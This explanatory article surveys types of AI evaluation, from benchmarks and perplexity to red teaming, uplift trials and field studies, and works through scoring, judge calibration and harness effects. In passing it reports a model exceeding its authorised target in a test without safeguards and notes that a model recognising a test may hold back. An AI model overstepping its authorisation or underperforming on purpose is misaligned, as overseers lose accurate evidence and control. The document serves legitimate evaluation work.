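# Types of AI evaluation, from automated tests to human-subject trials, trusted testers and field observation

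## What an AI evaluation is and how the types differ

An AI evaluation is an empirical assessment of an AI system's capabilities, behaviour or effects. Developers use evaluations to check whether a new version of a model improves on the last, businesses use them to choose between products, and regulators use them to decide which systems need extra precautions. Some evaluations take minutes, such as when a program gives a language model (a system that produces text) a set of exam questions and marks the answers. Others can take years, such as a study of how using the same model in a hospital affects patients.

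*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) defines evaluation as measuring a system's performance or impact, and distinguishes exploratory from directed work. In exploratory work, someone probes the system without a fixed plan, often to find out what deserves a proper test. In directed work, the evaluator picks a target, such as the risk of false medical advice, turns it into something observable, such as the share of answers that contradict a clinical guideline, and measures it. Someone then has to decide what share is acceptable, which is a value judgement that measurement can't settle. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) includes a purpose in its definition, which is to measure and anticipate a system's behaviour and societal impact to inform decisions about its use.

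### One chatbot, four questions

Suppose a parent asks a health chatbot how much paracetamol to give a feverish child. An evaluation could check whether the model can give the right dose, whether it does so in its reply, whether the parent understands the reply and measures out the right amount, or whether children whose parents use the chatbot end up healthier than they otherwise would.

An exam can test whether the model knows the correct dose. To test whether the chatbot will give that dose, an evaluator has to send the finished product the kind of message a worried parent writes and see whether it answers, hedges, refuses, or asks for the child's weight when the parent has left it out. To test whether parents understand the answer, the evaluator has to show it to actual parents and check how much medicine they would pour. Measuring the effect on health requires comparing families who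 have the chatbot with similar families who do not, over enough time for illness to occur. Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. For example, the chatbot may give a correct dose in milligrams that a parent misreads as millilitres.

*The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the same chain in general terms. The chain starts with a system's output, but an evaluator also needs to know whether people encounter that output, how they make sense of it, what they do with it and what effect follows. These later links can distinguish models whose outputs look alike. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) reports that models with comparable capability scores can behave differently and produce different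 outcomes for their users.

Most medical studies of language models sit near the start of the chain. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) identified 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025. Of these, 1,704 used exam-style tasks and 1,857 used simulated scenarios. The remaining 1,048 used real patient data, but a researcher can do that by running old records through a model, without any patient or doctor using it. Only 19 studies, about 0.4%, were prospective randomised trials, in which researchers decide by chance who gets the AI and then follow what happens.

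### The model and the product

A base model, also called a foundation or pretrained model, has learned only to predict text. Given the parent's question, it may well continue with three more questions, as a page from a parenting forum would. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further to follow requests and behave as an assistant. This training is a large part of why what a model knows can differ from what it will say, because it teaches the model when to answer, in what tone, and when to decline. An evaluator can test a base model without asking it to write anything, by giving it a multiple-choice question and comparing the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. Tests of an instruction-tuned model usually assess its written reply.

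The parent uses a product rather than either of these directly. The product adds an interface, standing instructions from the company, filters on inputs and outputs, and perhaps a search tool. Researchers draw the line between system and product in different places. Weidinger and colleagues define an "AI system" as a base model, with any further training and filters, that is ready to be integrated into a product. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by much the same team, extends the term to complete applications. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of people who evaluate language-model products for a living, criticizes the common methods because evaluators often apply them to a model in isolation, although users will encounter it inside a particular interface and workflow. If the health company changes its filter, the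 advice that reaches parents may change even though the model's exam score stays the same.

Even a test of the model alone needs a harness, the software that supplies the prompts and any tools and collects the answers. A poor harness can lower a good model's score.

### Five features that separate the types

An evaluation's name is a poor guide to what it involves. Burden and colleagues point out that a regulator checking whether a system is safe to release and a company checking whether it can automate a task both use the term "capability evaluations". Asking five questions about a study is safer than relying on its name: what it assesses, who supplies the inputs, who judges the result, whether anything is randomly assigned, and where it takes place.

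An evaluation can assess a model, a product, a person, or a whole domain such as a hospital system or a labour market. People can take part in a study without being what it assesses. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) treats human raters who score a model's outputs for harmfulness or truthfulness as measuring instruments, since the study doesn't record how the model changes what the raters can do. For example, when ten doctors grade a chatbot's answers, the study assesses the chatbot. If ten parents read those answers and the researchers record the medicine doses they choose, the study also assesses people.

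The inputs to an evaluation may come from a fixed list, a program that generates or adapts questions, testers trying to cause a failure, a simulated user (a language model playing a person), or ordinary people with their own purposes. With a fixed list, every model gets the same test. Ordinary people sometimes forget to mention important details, such as a child's weight, and a fixed list includes questions with those gaps only if its author thought of them.

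*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) classifies all AI evaluations solely by who or what judges the output, dividing them into automatic scoring, human evaluation and scoring by another model. Ordinary raters may favour long or assertive answers over accurate ones. Experts do better but are expensive and slow, so evaluators increasingly use a model instead. The choice of judge also affects what evaluators test. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which comprises nine countries and the European Union, warns that automation draws evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. It asks them to check automatic grades against human judgements on a representative sample.

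Random assignment matters most when the question is about effects on people. Parents who choose to consult a chatbot may be more anxious, or better educated, than parents who do not, and their children's health might differ for those reasons alone. If chance decides who gets access, these differences tend to balance out. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites random assignment as a feature that distinguishes randomised trials from benchmarks, which compare a model's outputs with a fixed set of answers and have no participants to assign.

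An evaluation may take place on a server, in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), in a laboratory, through an online survey, or in the clinic or office where people use the system. Burden and colleagues note that testing in a real setting can be impractical, unsafe or unethical, and that an artificial task sometimes isolates the property evaluators want to measure more accurately.

### Cost, speed, realism and validity

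The resources an evaluation needs include money, computing and the time of staff, experts and participants. Speed means how long it takes to get from a question to a usable answer, including the time for recruitment and ethical approval. If a method is slow, the system may have changed before the result arrives.

Realism is how closely the conditions of a test resemble those of actual use. It has several components, and a study can have one without the others. For example, real users may work on invented tasks, or an agent (a model that acts through software tools) may do a real job on live websites with no user present. Realism differs from validity, which is whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The usual account of validity comes from the social sciences, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adapts it to AI.

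A test has construct validity if it measures what it is said to measure. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of a test that lacks it. A model can raise its accuracy on multiple-choice questions by guessing when it doesn't know the answer, but guessing does harm when a doctor relies on the model for a decision. Trials with people can have the same problem, since fluent AI prose can raise the marks on participants' essays without improving their reasoning.

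A study has internal validity if what it varied caused the difference it measured. Randomisation helps, but an AI study can still lose internal validity if people in the comparison group use a chatbot at home, colleagues share AI output with them, or the company updates the model partway through.

A result has external validity if it carries over to other people, tasks, systems and settings. If a trial tests one model version with young, computer-literate volunteers, applying its result to elderly patients or next year's model takes an argument or another study. Realism usually helps external validity, but it would be a mistake to rank methods on realism alone. More realistic studies can have weaker internal validity because researchers have less control over who uses what.

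*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adds a statistical requirement that the data be sufficient for the claimed effect, and sets a strict significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI brings these distinctions into regulation by requiring model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

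### The published typologies

Several groups have tried to sort evaluations into types, and the best-known scheme is probably the three layers proposed by Weidinger and colleagues. The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, including outputs, training data and energy use. The human interaction layer covers effects on people who use the system, and the systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the environment. For misinformation, an evaluator might measure how often a model states falsehoods, whether readers believe them, and whether trust in shared media declines. The boundaries between layers are gradual, and evaluators can work on all three at once. For example, adversarial testing measures capability, but a researcher who also records how hard the testers had to work is measuring human interaction too.

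The same team surveyed the safety evaluations known to its members and reviewers up to 10 October 2023. Of these, 85.6% addressed capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact, according to *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023). These figures are now three years old, and they are shares of published methods and studies, so they don't measure how often anyone ran each test. Rauh and colleagues extended the search to 15 December 2023, labelled more than 200 evaluations and found the same shortage of work on human interaction and systemic impact.

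Later counts show a similar pattern but use different categories, so they can't be used to update those percentages. Of more than 125 papers that Burden and colleagues examined, 57% belonged to benchmarking and 3.2% (four papers) to real-world impact. They chose papers for variety, so their sample shows the range of approaches rather than how common each one is. The count by Chen and colleagues is newer and far larger but covers only medicine.

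The three layers classify evaluations by what they study, regardless of method. An interview about a chatbot's usability and a randomised experiment on its users both belong to the human interaction layer, although only the experiment can show which effects the chatbot caused.

NIST's ARIA programme sorts evaluations by method into three levels. Model testing gives an application a predefined set of prompts, red teaming has people try to make it break its rules, and field testing has people use it in realistic settings. Annotators label the dialogues from all three in the same way, so NIST can compare the levels directly, which is harder when each method has its own measures. The pilot's field testing was less realistic than the name suggests, because people weren't using the application in their ordinary lives. The instructions printed in NIST (2025) gave testers a short session on a topic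 of their choice, then set scenarios such as planning a meal around their dietary needs. A questionnaire then asked how likely they were to prepare the recommended meal. None of the three levels includes a comparison with people who lack the application or a later check on what testers did. A more recent NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is more flexible. It offers a four-stage procedure that an organisation can use to assemble an assessment for its own purposes, rather than a fixed list of types.

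Kapoor and colleagues arrange capability tests along a gradient with five levels:

1. single questions with single answers
2. open-ended chat
3. agent benchmarks that score only the outcome
4. agent benchmarks whose evaluators also read the logs of what the agent did
5. open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts one or a few long, realistic tasks and people closely examine its conduct

Five dimensions determine where a test falls on the gradient: the openness of the setting, the length and complexity of the task, the number of tasks, whether humans may step in, and how evaluators judge the result. The same task can fall at different points depending on who grades it. GDPval, OpenAI's set of long professional tasks, resembles an open-world evaluation when experts grade the work and an ordinary agent benchmark when a model does. The gradient is the most detailed of these schemes on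 what AI can do, but it covers only tests of models and agents, which excludes, for example, a study of whether parents understand medical advice.

The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science comes closer to a full list. It covers automated evaluations, both multiple-choice and open-ended, and lists other types as outside its scope: red-team tests, agentic evaluations, expert capability assessments, propensity evaluations (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way), human uplift studies (how much AI improves people's performance compared with an alternative such as internet search) and open-world evaluations. These types overlap because some are defined by their method and others by what they measure. For example, red-team tests and automated tests can both measure propensity. The guide omits field experiments, observation of AI in ordinary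 use and persuasion trials, which measure changes in belief rather than gains in performance. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses a shorter list for weapons and hacking risks: automated assessments, expert red teaming and human uplift trials. That list makes sense for deliberate misuse, but it would miss the harm a chatbot does to well-meaning users.

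Burden and colleagues cover the widest range of evaluations. They annotated papers by goals, methods and research culture and found six paradigms. Benchmarking compares systems on standard tasks, while "evals", in their narrow sense of the word, test for dangerous behaviour. Construct-oriented work infers underlying abilities from patterns of answers, and exploratory work tests hypotheses about how a system reasons. Real-world impact studies measure what changes when people use AI. The sixth paradigm, test, evaluation, verification and validation, comes from engineering and seeks guarantees about systems such as self-driving cars. Their survey excludes interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. It also excludes research on how people react to AI or think about it, which makes it less useful to anyone interested in trust or over-reliance.

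None of these schemes uses all five features. The table below uses them all to compare the main types of evaluation. It gives the usual case for each type, but individual studies often mix types.

| Type | What is assessed | Who supplies the inputs | Who judges the result | Random assignment | Where it takes place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Base or instruction-tuned model | Authors of a fixed set of tasks | Program or another model | None | Server |
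| Agent benchmark | Model with its harness and tools | Authors of the tasks; the software environment responds | Program, sometimes with a reading of the logs | None | Sandbox |
| Open-world evaluation | AI agent | Researchers who set one or a few long tasks; often live services too | People who read the logs and inspect the work | None | Often live services, sometimes a sandbox |
| Test with simulated users | Model or product | Language model playing a person | Program, model or human raters | Usually none | Simulated conversation |
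| Red teaming | Model or product, with its safeguards | People or programs trying to cause failures | The testers, other raters or a model | Usually none | Test access to the system |
| Trusted-tester programme | Model or product before general release | Invited people and organisations | The testers, through their reports | Usually none | Testers' own work or a test environment |
| Trial of persuasion or manipulation | Person's beliefs or choices | Participants in conversation with the AI | Measured change in the participants | Usually, to the AI or a comparison | Laboratory or online study |
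| Uplift trial | Person's performance with AI | Participants working on set tasks | Experts, a rubric or a test of the finished work | Usually, to AI access or an alternative | Laboratory or online study |
| Field experiment | Person, team or organisation | People doing their ordinary work or activities | Work records, health outcomes or other measures | Often, to AI access or none | Workplace, clinic, school or home |
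| Field observation | Product in use, its users or a domain | Ordinary users | Researchers using logs, incident reports, interviews or statistics | None | Wherever people already use the system |

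## Automated tests of base models and instruction-tuned models

An automated test scores a model's response to each item and averages the scores. Most steps in this process involve a choice that can change the result, and the choices differ between base models, which only continue text, and instruction-tuned models, which reply to requests. This multiple-choice item illustrates how: "A child has just had a dose of paracetamol. How long should the parent wait before giving another?" Option A is "two hours" and option B, the correct one, is "at least four hours".

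### Scoring a base model by probability

Evaluators get a base model to answer a question by placing a few solved questions before it, all laid out as the word "Question", the question, the word "Answer" and the answer. After five of these, for example, the most natural continuation of the sixth "Answer" is an answer to the real question. This method, called few-shot prompting, doesn't change the model's learned parameters, so the examples mainly show the model the format. The examples should come from a separate set of questions, and every model in a comparison should get the same ones in the same order, because a different selection or order can change the score.

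The model doesn't have to write anything. It processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. The evaluator adds each option to the prompt in turn and reads off the probabilities of its tokens. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole option. Because such products quickly become tiny, software adds the logarithms instead:

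log P(option | prompt) = Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

These logarithms are negative, and a value closer to zero means a more probable option. Suppose that each word is one token, that the full stop is another, and that a model gives the following values (natural logarithms):

| Option | Log-probability of each token | Total | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "two hours." | -4.5, -0.5, -1.0 | -6.0 | -2.0 |
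| B: "at least four hours." | -3.6, -0.2, -2.5, -0.4, -0.8 | -7.5 | -1.5 |

Scoring by the total selects A, which is about 4.5 times as probable as B, so the model gets the item wrong. Scoring the same model by the average per token selects B, which is correct.

Neither rule is right in general. Totals favour short options because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Averages can overcorrect for this. In the example, "least" lowers B's total log-probability by only 0.2 because few other words follow "at" in such a sentence, so it improves B's average even if the model knows nothing about paracetamol. A third rule subtracts the log-probability the option would have without the question, to measure how much more likely the question made it. Evaluators can also avoid the length problem by printing both options in the prompt and comparing only the probabilities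 of the letters "A" and "B". That works if the model can connect each letter with the option beside it, which weak base models often can't.

Likelihood scoring takes little compute and gives the same result each time, but *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* warns that it can overrate models that suit a benchmark's prompt and answer format. It also supplies the correct answer, so a model that assigns a higher probability to "at least four hours" than to one alternative might never have produced that advice unprompted.

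### Prediction loss and perplexity

The same arithmetic works on text that contains no question. An evaluator takes a passage on which the model has not trained, looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms over the N tokens:

loss = -(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)

This is the prediction loss, also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a guide from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, defines perplexity as the exponential of this loss, e^loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model gets "I really like", and the evaluator looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". A probability of 0.05 would add 3.0 to the sum, and 0.5 would add 0.7. A model that gave every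 correct token a probability of 0.5 would have a perplexity of 2, the same as for predicting a fair coin toss.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) makes testing software called Inspect, whose documentation page *Perplexity* describes two scorers. One measures perplexity over every token of a text, and the other over only the tokens of an answer that follows a prompt.

Loss is useful during training because every token contributes a measurement, and small improvements show up while scores on a hard benchmark are still no better than guessing. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. On this view, loss tracks that intelligence, which matters most, and developers could also use loss to compare models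 and inform shared safety standards.

Pachocki also released OpenAI's own record, and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures, including about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are averages of natural logarithms per token, as Raschka describes them, the typical probability of the correct next token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 50%. The arithmetic doesn't explain why such small increases in probability should accompany such large differences in capability. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post, quotes the AI researcher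 Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. People matched capabilities to losses afterwards, by testing finished models.

The trend in loss attracted more attention than the levels. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the research organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined lines to the published losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. However, METR's range for this multiple is roughly four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

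Such a break could mean that research on pretraining (the first stage of training, on text prediction) has sped up. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests instead that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. Catching up could therefore account for some of the sharp bend in OpenAI's trend, but not for the bend in Anthropic's.

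The break could also come partly from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's sample of text is small, and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A new tokenizer can change the loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well. Suppose two models each give the same 100-byte passage a total log-probability of -60. The loss is 3.0 per token for a model whose tokenizer cuts the passage into 20 tokens, and 2.0 for one whose tokenizer cuts it into 30. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, by Taylor and McCoy, proposes a normalisation to remove this effect. Raschka recommends a simpler one, dividing by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens, which gives both models 0.87 bits per byte. The text must still be encoded and prepared in the same way for both models.

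A lower loss does not always mean more correct answers, even on the same text. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model must also be correspondingly more accurate to get a better perplexity. For example, two models might answer the same ten yes-or-no questions. The first gets nine right, giving the correct answer a probability of 0.9 each time, but gives the correct answer to the tenth a probability of only 0.001. Its average loss is 0.79. The second gets eight right at 0.7 and misses two at 0.4, for an average loss of 0.47. The second model therefore has the better perplexity, although it is less accurate. It may be the better choice if confident errors are especially harmful, but not if the evaluator wants the most correct answers.

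### Prompting and grading an instruction-tuned model

To put the paracetamol question to an instruction-tuned model, the harness wraps the question in the chat format the developer used in training. This format usually includes markers that open the user's and the model's turns, and sometimes standing instructions. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* reports that some models fail dramatically when an evaluator leaves the format out, and that even the spacing of tokens can shift the score a lot. A low score may therefore come from a formatting bug.

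Before the model replies, the evaluator has to set how long the reply may be, how much reasoning the model may do first and how random its word choice is. With randomness, the model can get the same item right on one run and wrong on the next, so it helps to run each item several times and average the results.

A program has to find the answer in the model's reply, and this step, called extraction, often causes problems. For example, a program might take the last capital A or B that stands alone. If the model replies "B, because two hours is too soon. A pharmacist can advise you," the program records the A from "A pharmacist" and marks a correct answer wrong. Asking for a final line such as "Answer: B" makes extraction easier, but the test then also measures whether the model follows formatting instructions. Unreadable replies, refusals and wrong answers all score zero but have different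 causes, so a useful report counts them separately.

Simple rules can grade some answers well, for example by comparing numbers or running generated code against a set of checks. Free text is harder to grade. The older metric ROUGE counts the words or phrases a reply shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "wait at least four hours", the dangerous reply "wait at least two hours" shares four of its five words, while the acceptable reply "every 4–6 hours, no sooner" shares only one. BERTScore compares meanings instead of words, but it still measures resemblance to a reference rather than correctness.

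For this reason, evaluators often have another language model grade the replies. This judge can score each reply or choose the better of two. The method scales well and handles differently worded replies, but *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* points out that the results inherit the judge's biases and failures. In paired comparisons, a judge may prefer whichever reply comes first, which an evaluator can check by swapping the order.

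The main safeguard is to calibrate the judge against a sample that experts have graded. Suppose experts accept 120 of 200 replies, and a model judge accepts 114 of those 120 plus 16 of the 80 that the experts rejected. The judge agrees with the experts on 89% of replies, but its grades produce a score of 65% instead of 60%. Its errors also shrink the differences between models. At the same error rates, a model that experts would score at 90% would receive 87.5%, so a 30-point gap between the two models would shrink to 22.5 points.

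If the error rates are known, the evaluator can correct the score:

true score = (reported score - false acceptance rate) / (true acceptance rate - false acceptance rate)

In this example, the corrected rate is (0.65 - 0.20) / (0.95 - 0.20) = 0.60. The correction fails if the judge is more lenient with some models than with others, for example with those that write in its own style. The expert sample should therefore include replies from every model in the comparison. It also needs enough bad replies, because when 95% of replies are good, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the experts 95% of the time.

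### How precise a score is

A benchmark contains only some of the questions its authors could have asked. If a model gets 320 of 400 items right, another 400 items of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. The standard error estimates the size of this variation from the score p and the number of items n:

standard error = sqrt(p(1-p)/n) = sqrt(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02

The score is 80% with a standard error of 2 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 84%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many items.

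Suppose a second model gets 332 of the same items right, or 83%. Because both models answered the same questions, the evaluator can ignore the items on which they agree. If the second model alone got 20 items right and the first alone got 8, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points. The second model's lead of 3 points is more than twice that, so it is hard to attribute to chance. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error would be about 2.7 points, and chance could easily produce the same lead. Evaluators can make the item-by-item comparison without further testing if they keep the result for each item, not only the total.

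The simple formula assumes that the items are independent, but many benchmarks include several questions about one passage or one patient. In the extreme case, where a model gets all ten questions about each patient right or all ten wrong, 400 items carry as much information as 40, and the standard error is 6.3 points instead of 2. The formula also fails for a perfect score. It gives a standard error of zero, although 400 right out of 400 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.75%.

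These calculations do not account for systematic errors, such as a judge that is too lenient or a program that extracts the wrong letter. Adding test items makes the score more precise but does not correct these errors.

### What each stage of training can reveal

According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the harness lets the model apply it. Base-model tests come closest to measuring the knowledge gained in pretraining. Developers can run them during pretraining, before spending anything on later training. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* gives the example of a small model that drops 20 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after a change in its training data. The drop alone shows that something has gone wrong, so the absolute score hardly matters. Base-model tests can also reveal latent ability. If a base model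 gives high probability to correct solutions but rarely writes them when asked, further training may bring the ability out.

The most direct evidence on how well base-model scores predict the finished model's performance comes from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026). Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. All had publicly available weights and were released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of the base model behind each one. A linear formula based on that loss and the finished model's release date accounted for 90% of the variation in the finished models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many benchmarks.

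Release date has a large effect in that formula. At the same base-model loss, models scored 6.9 ECI points higher for each year later they were released (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). That is 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved, so about half of the progress came from something other than better prediction, most likely improvements in later training. Ivanov concludes that a cap on perplexity might at most halve the pace of AI progress, if the pattern also holds for the leading closed models, which is uncertain. The sample of nineteen models is small, and a formula that fits past models may do worse on new ones. Loss measured on web text gave much the same answer as loss measured on code, which helps OpenAI's case by weakening the objection that its code sample favours recent models trained more heavily on code.

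OpenAI's models show how far the two kinds of score can diverge. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came after pretraining. Loss then fell steeply in 2026, but Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a matching break in trend. In a research note of 5 December, METR tentatively explains this by suggesting that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning. A model can improve at this while its loss barely changes. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki's post says that written reasoning does not lower perplexity.

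Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) makes a similar point for Anthropic. Loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress sped up at about the time developers were using more reinforcement learning and letting models reason for longer. The exception was WeirdML V2, a test that allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers should therefore use loss to check whether pretraining is going well, but they have to test the finished model to find out what it can do.

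Some behaviours, such as declining to answer, hardly exist before tuning. A base model scored by likelihood always picks an option, whereas an instruction-tuned model can guess, refuse, reply "I don't know" or request missing information, such as a child's weight. Whether guessing improves a model's score depends on the scoring rule. Suppose one model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, while another gets 55 right and 5 wrong and replies "I don't know" to the other 40. Accuracy ranks the first model higher, 60 to 55. If a point is deducted for each wrong answer, the second model wins by 50 to 20. For medical advice, declining to guess may be worth more than five extra correct answers, but accuracy gives no credit for it.

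Refusals can also make a model seem less knowledgeable than it is. Suppose a developer asks a model 100 questions about making dangerous chemicals, and it refuses 40, answers 45 correctly and gets 15 wrong. Its score is 45%. Its score on the questions it answered is 75%, but that doesn't measure its knowledge either, because the questions it refused were probably not typical of the rest. To find out what the model could contribute to an attack, developers also test a version trained not to refuse, often called a helpful-only model. They do this because safeguards can fail, and if a model's weights are public, anyone with modest skill can train the refusals away.

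Developers need to test both the helpful-only version, to estimate the underlying danger, and the released version, to see how much of that danger the safeguards remove. They can also test a model with its surrounding filters and monitors switched off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in one test without production safeguards. A low score from a helpful-only model is still weak evidence of safety, because better prompts, better tools or more training might raise it, and a model that recognises the test may hold back.

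### How much the harness can change a score

A model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games, can depend heavily on the harness. The model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with one harness and 70.3% with another, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%.

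ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the foundation that runs the test, explains the difference between the two set-ups. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The alternative, a "Provider Adapter", also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories, so the model can build on earlier work instead of reconstructing it. The foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2, with both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort. The results, with the cost of each run, were:

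| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Raising the effort from medium to maximum added 24 points with the standard harness but almost nothing with the adapter, because the model was already near the top at medium effort. An evaluator who used only the standard harness would have concluded that the model needs a lot of reasoning to play the games well, when much of that reasoning was making up for lost memory. More effort also made the runs cheaper, since the model finished the games in fewer moves.

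The standard harness holds conditions constant across companies, which suits a ranking. The result with the adapter is closer to what the model can do with software built for it, which matters more to a company using that software or to a regulator worried about the model's full ability. The choice of harness can also change the ranking. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with about 80%, ahead of the model that reached 100% with its adapter. Even identical conditions may favor some models, because a model trained to keep good notes will lose less when it can keep only its notes.

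A benchmark score should be reported with the harness, prompts, tools, reasoning effort and budget used to produce it. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gives a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and calls the benchmark saturated, but that sentence does not mention the harness, so a reader could easily miss that the same model had scored 62.7% under the standard conditions. For safety decisions, the usual remedy is to try several harnesses, report the best result and record how much effort went into finding it. This search is part of elicitation, and stopping it early makes a model look less capable than it is.

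### Contamination, saturation and the pull of easy scoring

Contamination occurs when training data contain the test items or close copies of them. If a model has memorised 10% of a benchmark and would get 70% of the rest right, it scores 73%. A benchmark ten times as long would show the same inflation if the model had memorised the same share. Evaluators can search the training data for copies when the developer allows it, and can reword the questions to see whether the score falls. New or private items are less likely to be in the training data. Ivanov measured loss on text that postdates the models' training data, and OpenAI used its own unpublished code.

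Private items also have drawbacks. Outsiders can't inspect them for errors or rerun the test, and in OpenAI's case they can't check whether similar code reached the training data. Testing a commercial model also usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers. One compromise is to publish part of a benchmark, keep a matching part private, and compare the scores on the two. A model that does much better on the public part was probably trained on some of it.

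Saturation occurs when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between them. At that point, a few errors in the answer key can matter more than real differences between models. MMLU became saturated some time ago, and benchmarks now saturate much faster. Faisal reports that the winning score in the annual contest on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test of visual puzzles, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. OpenAI describes the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, as saturated at 98%.

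When models saturate a benchmark, evaluators can switch to a harder one. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* cites advice from Ofir Press, who created the programming benchmark SWE-bench, that a benchmark is too easy to be useful if the top model already scores 80% at launch. He suggests a starting score of 0.1% to 10%. The ARC Prize Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. However, scores on a new test can't be compared with earlier results unless some models take both versions. Evaluators can sometimes learn more from the old test by measuring something else, such as the number of actions a model takes. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, and such counts can still distinguish between models that all win the game. A saturated benchmark can also help detect faults, because a sudden drop in a new model version's score means that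 something has broken.

Choosing tasks because they are easy to score is a harder mistake to notice, since the resulting benchmark may be clean, difficult and precise. Multiple-choice questions are popular largely because programs can mark them. Press illustrates the problem with a patient who tells a doctor that their elbow hurts and then asks the doctor to choose option C. Real patients don't supply a list of possible answers. Press suggests asking whether a system that solved the benchmark would make anyone more productive. SWE-bench passes this check because its tasks come from real software problems that programmers had reported.

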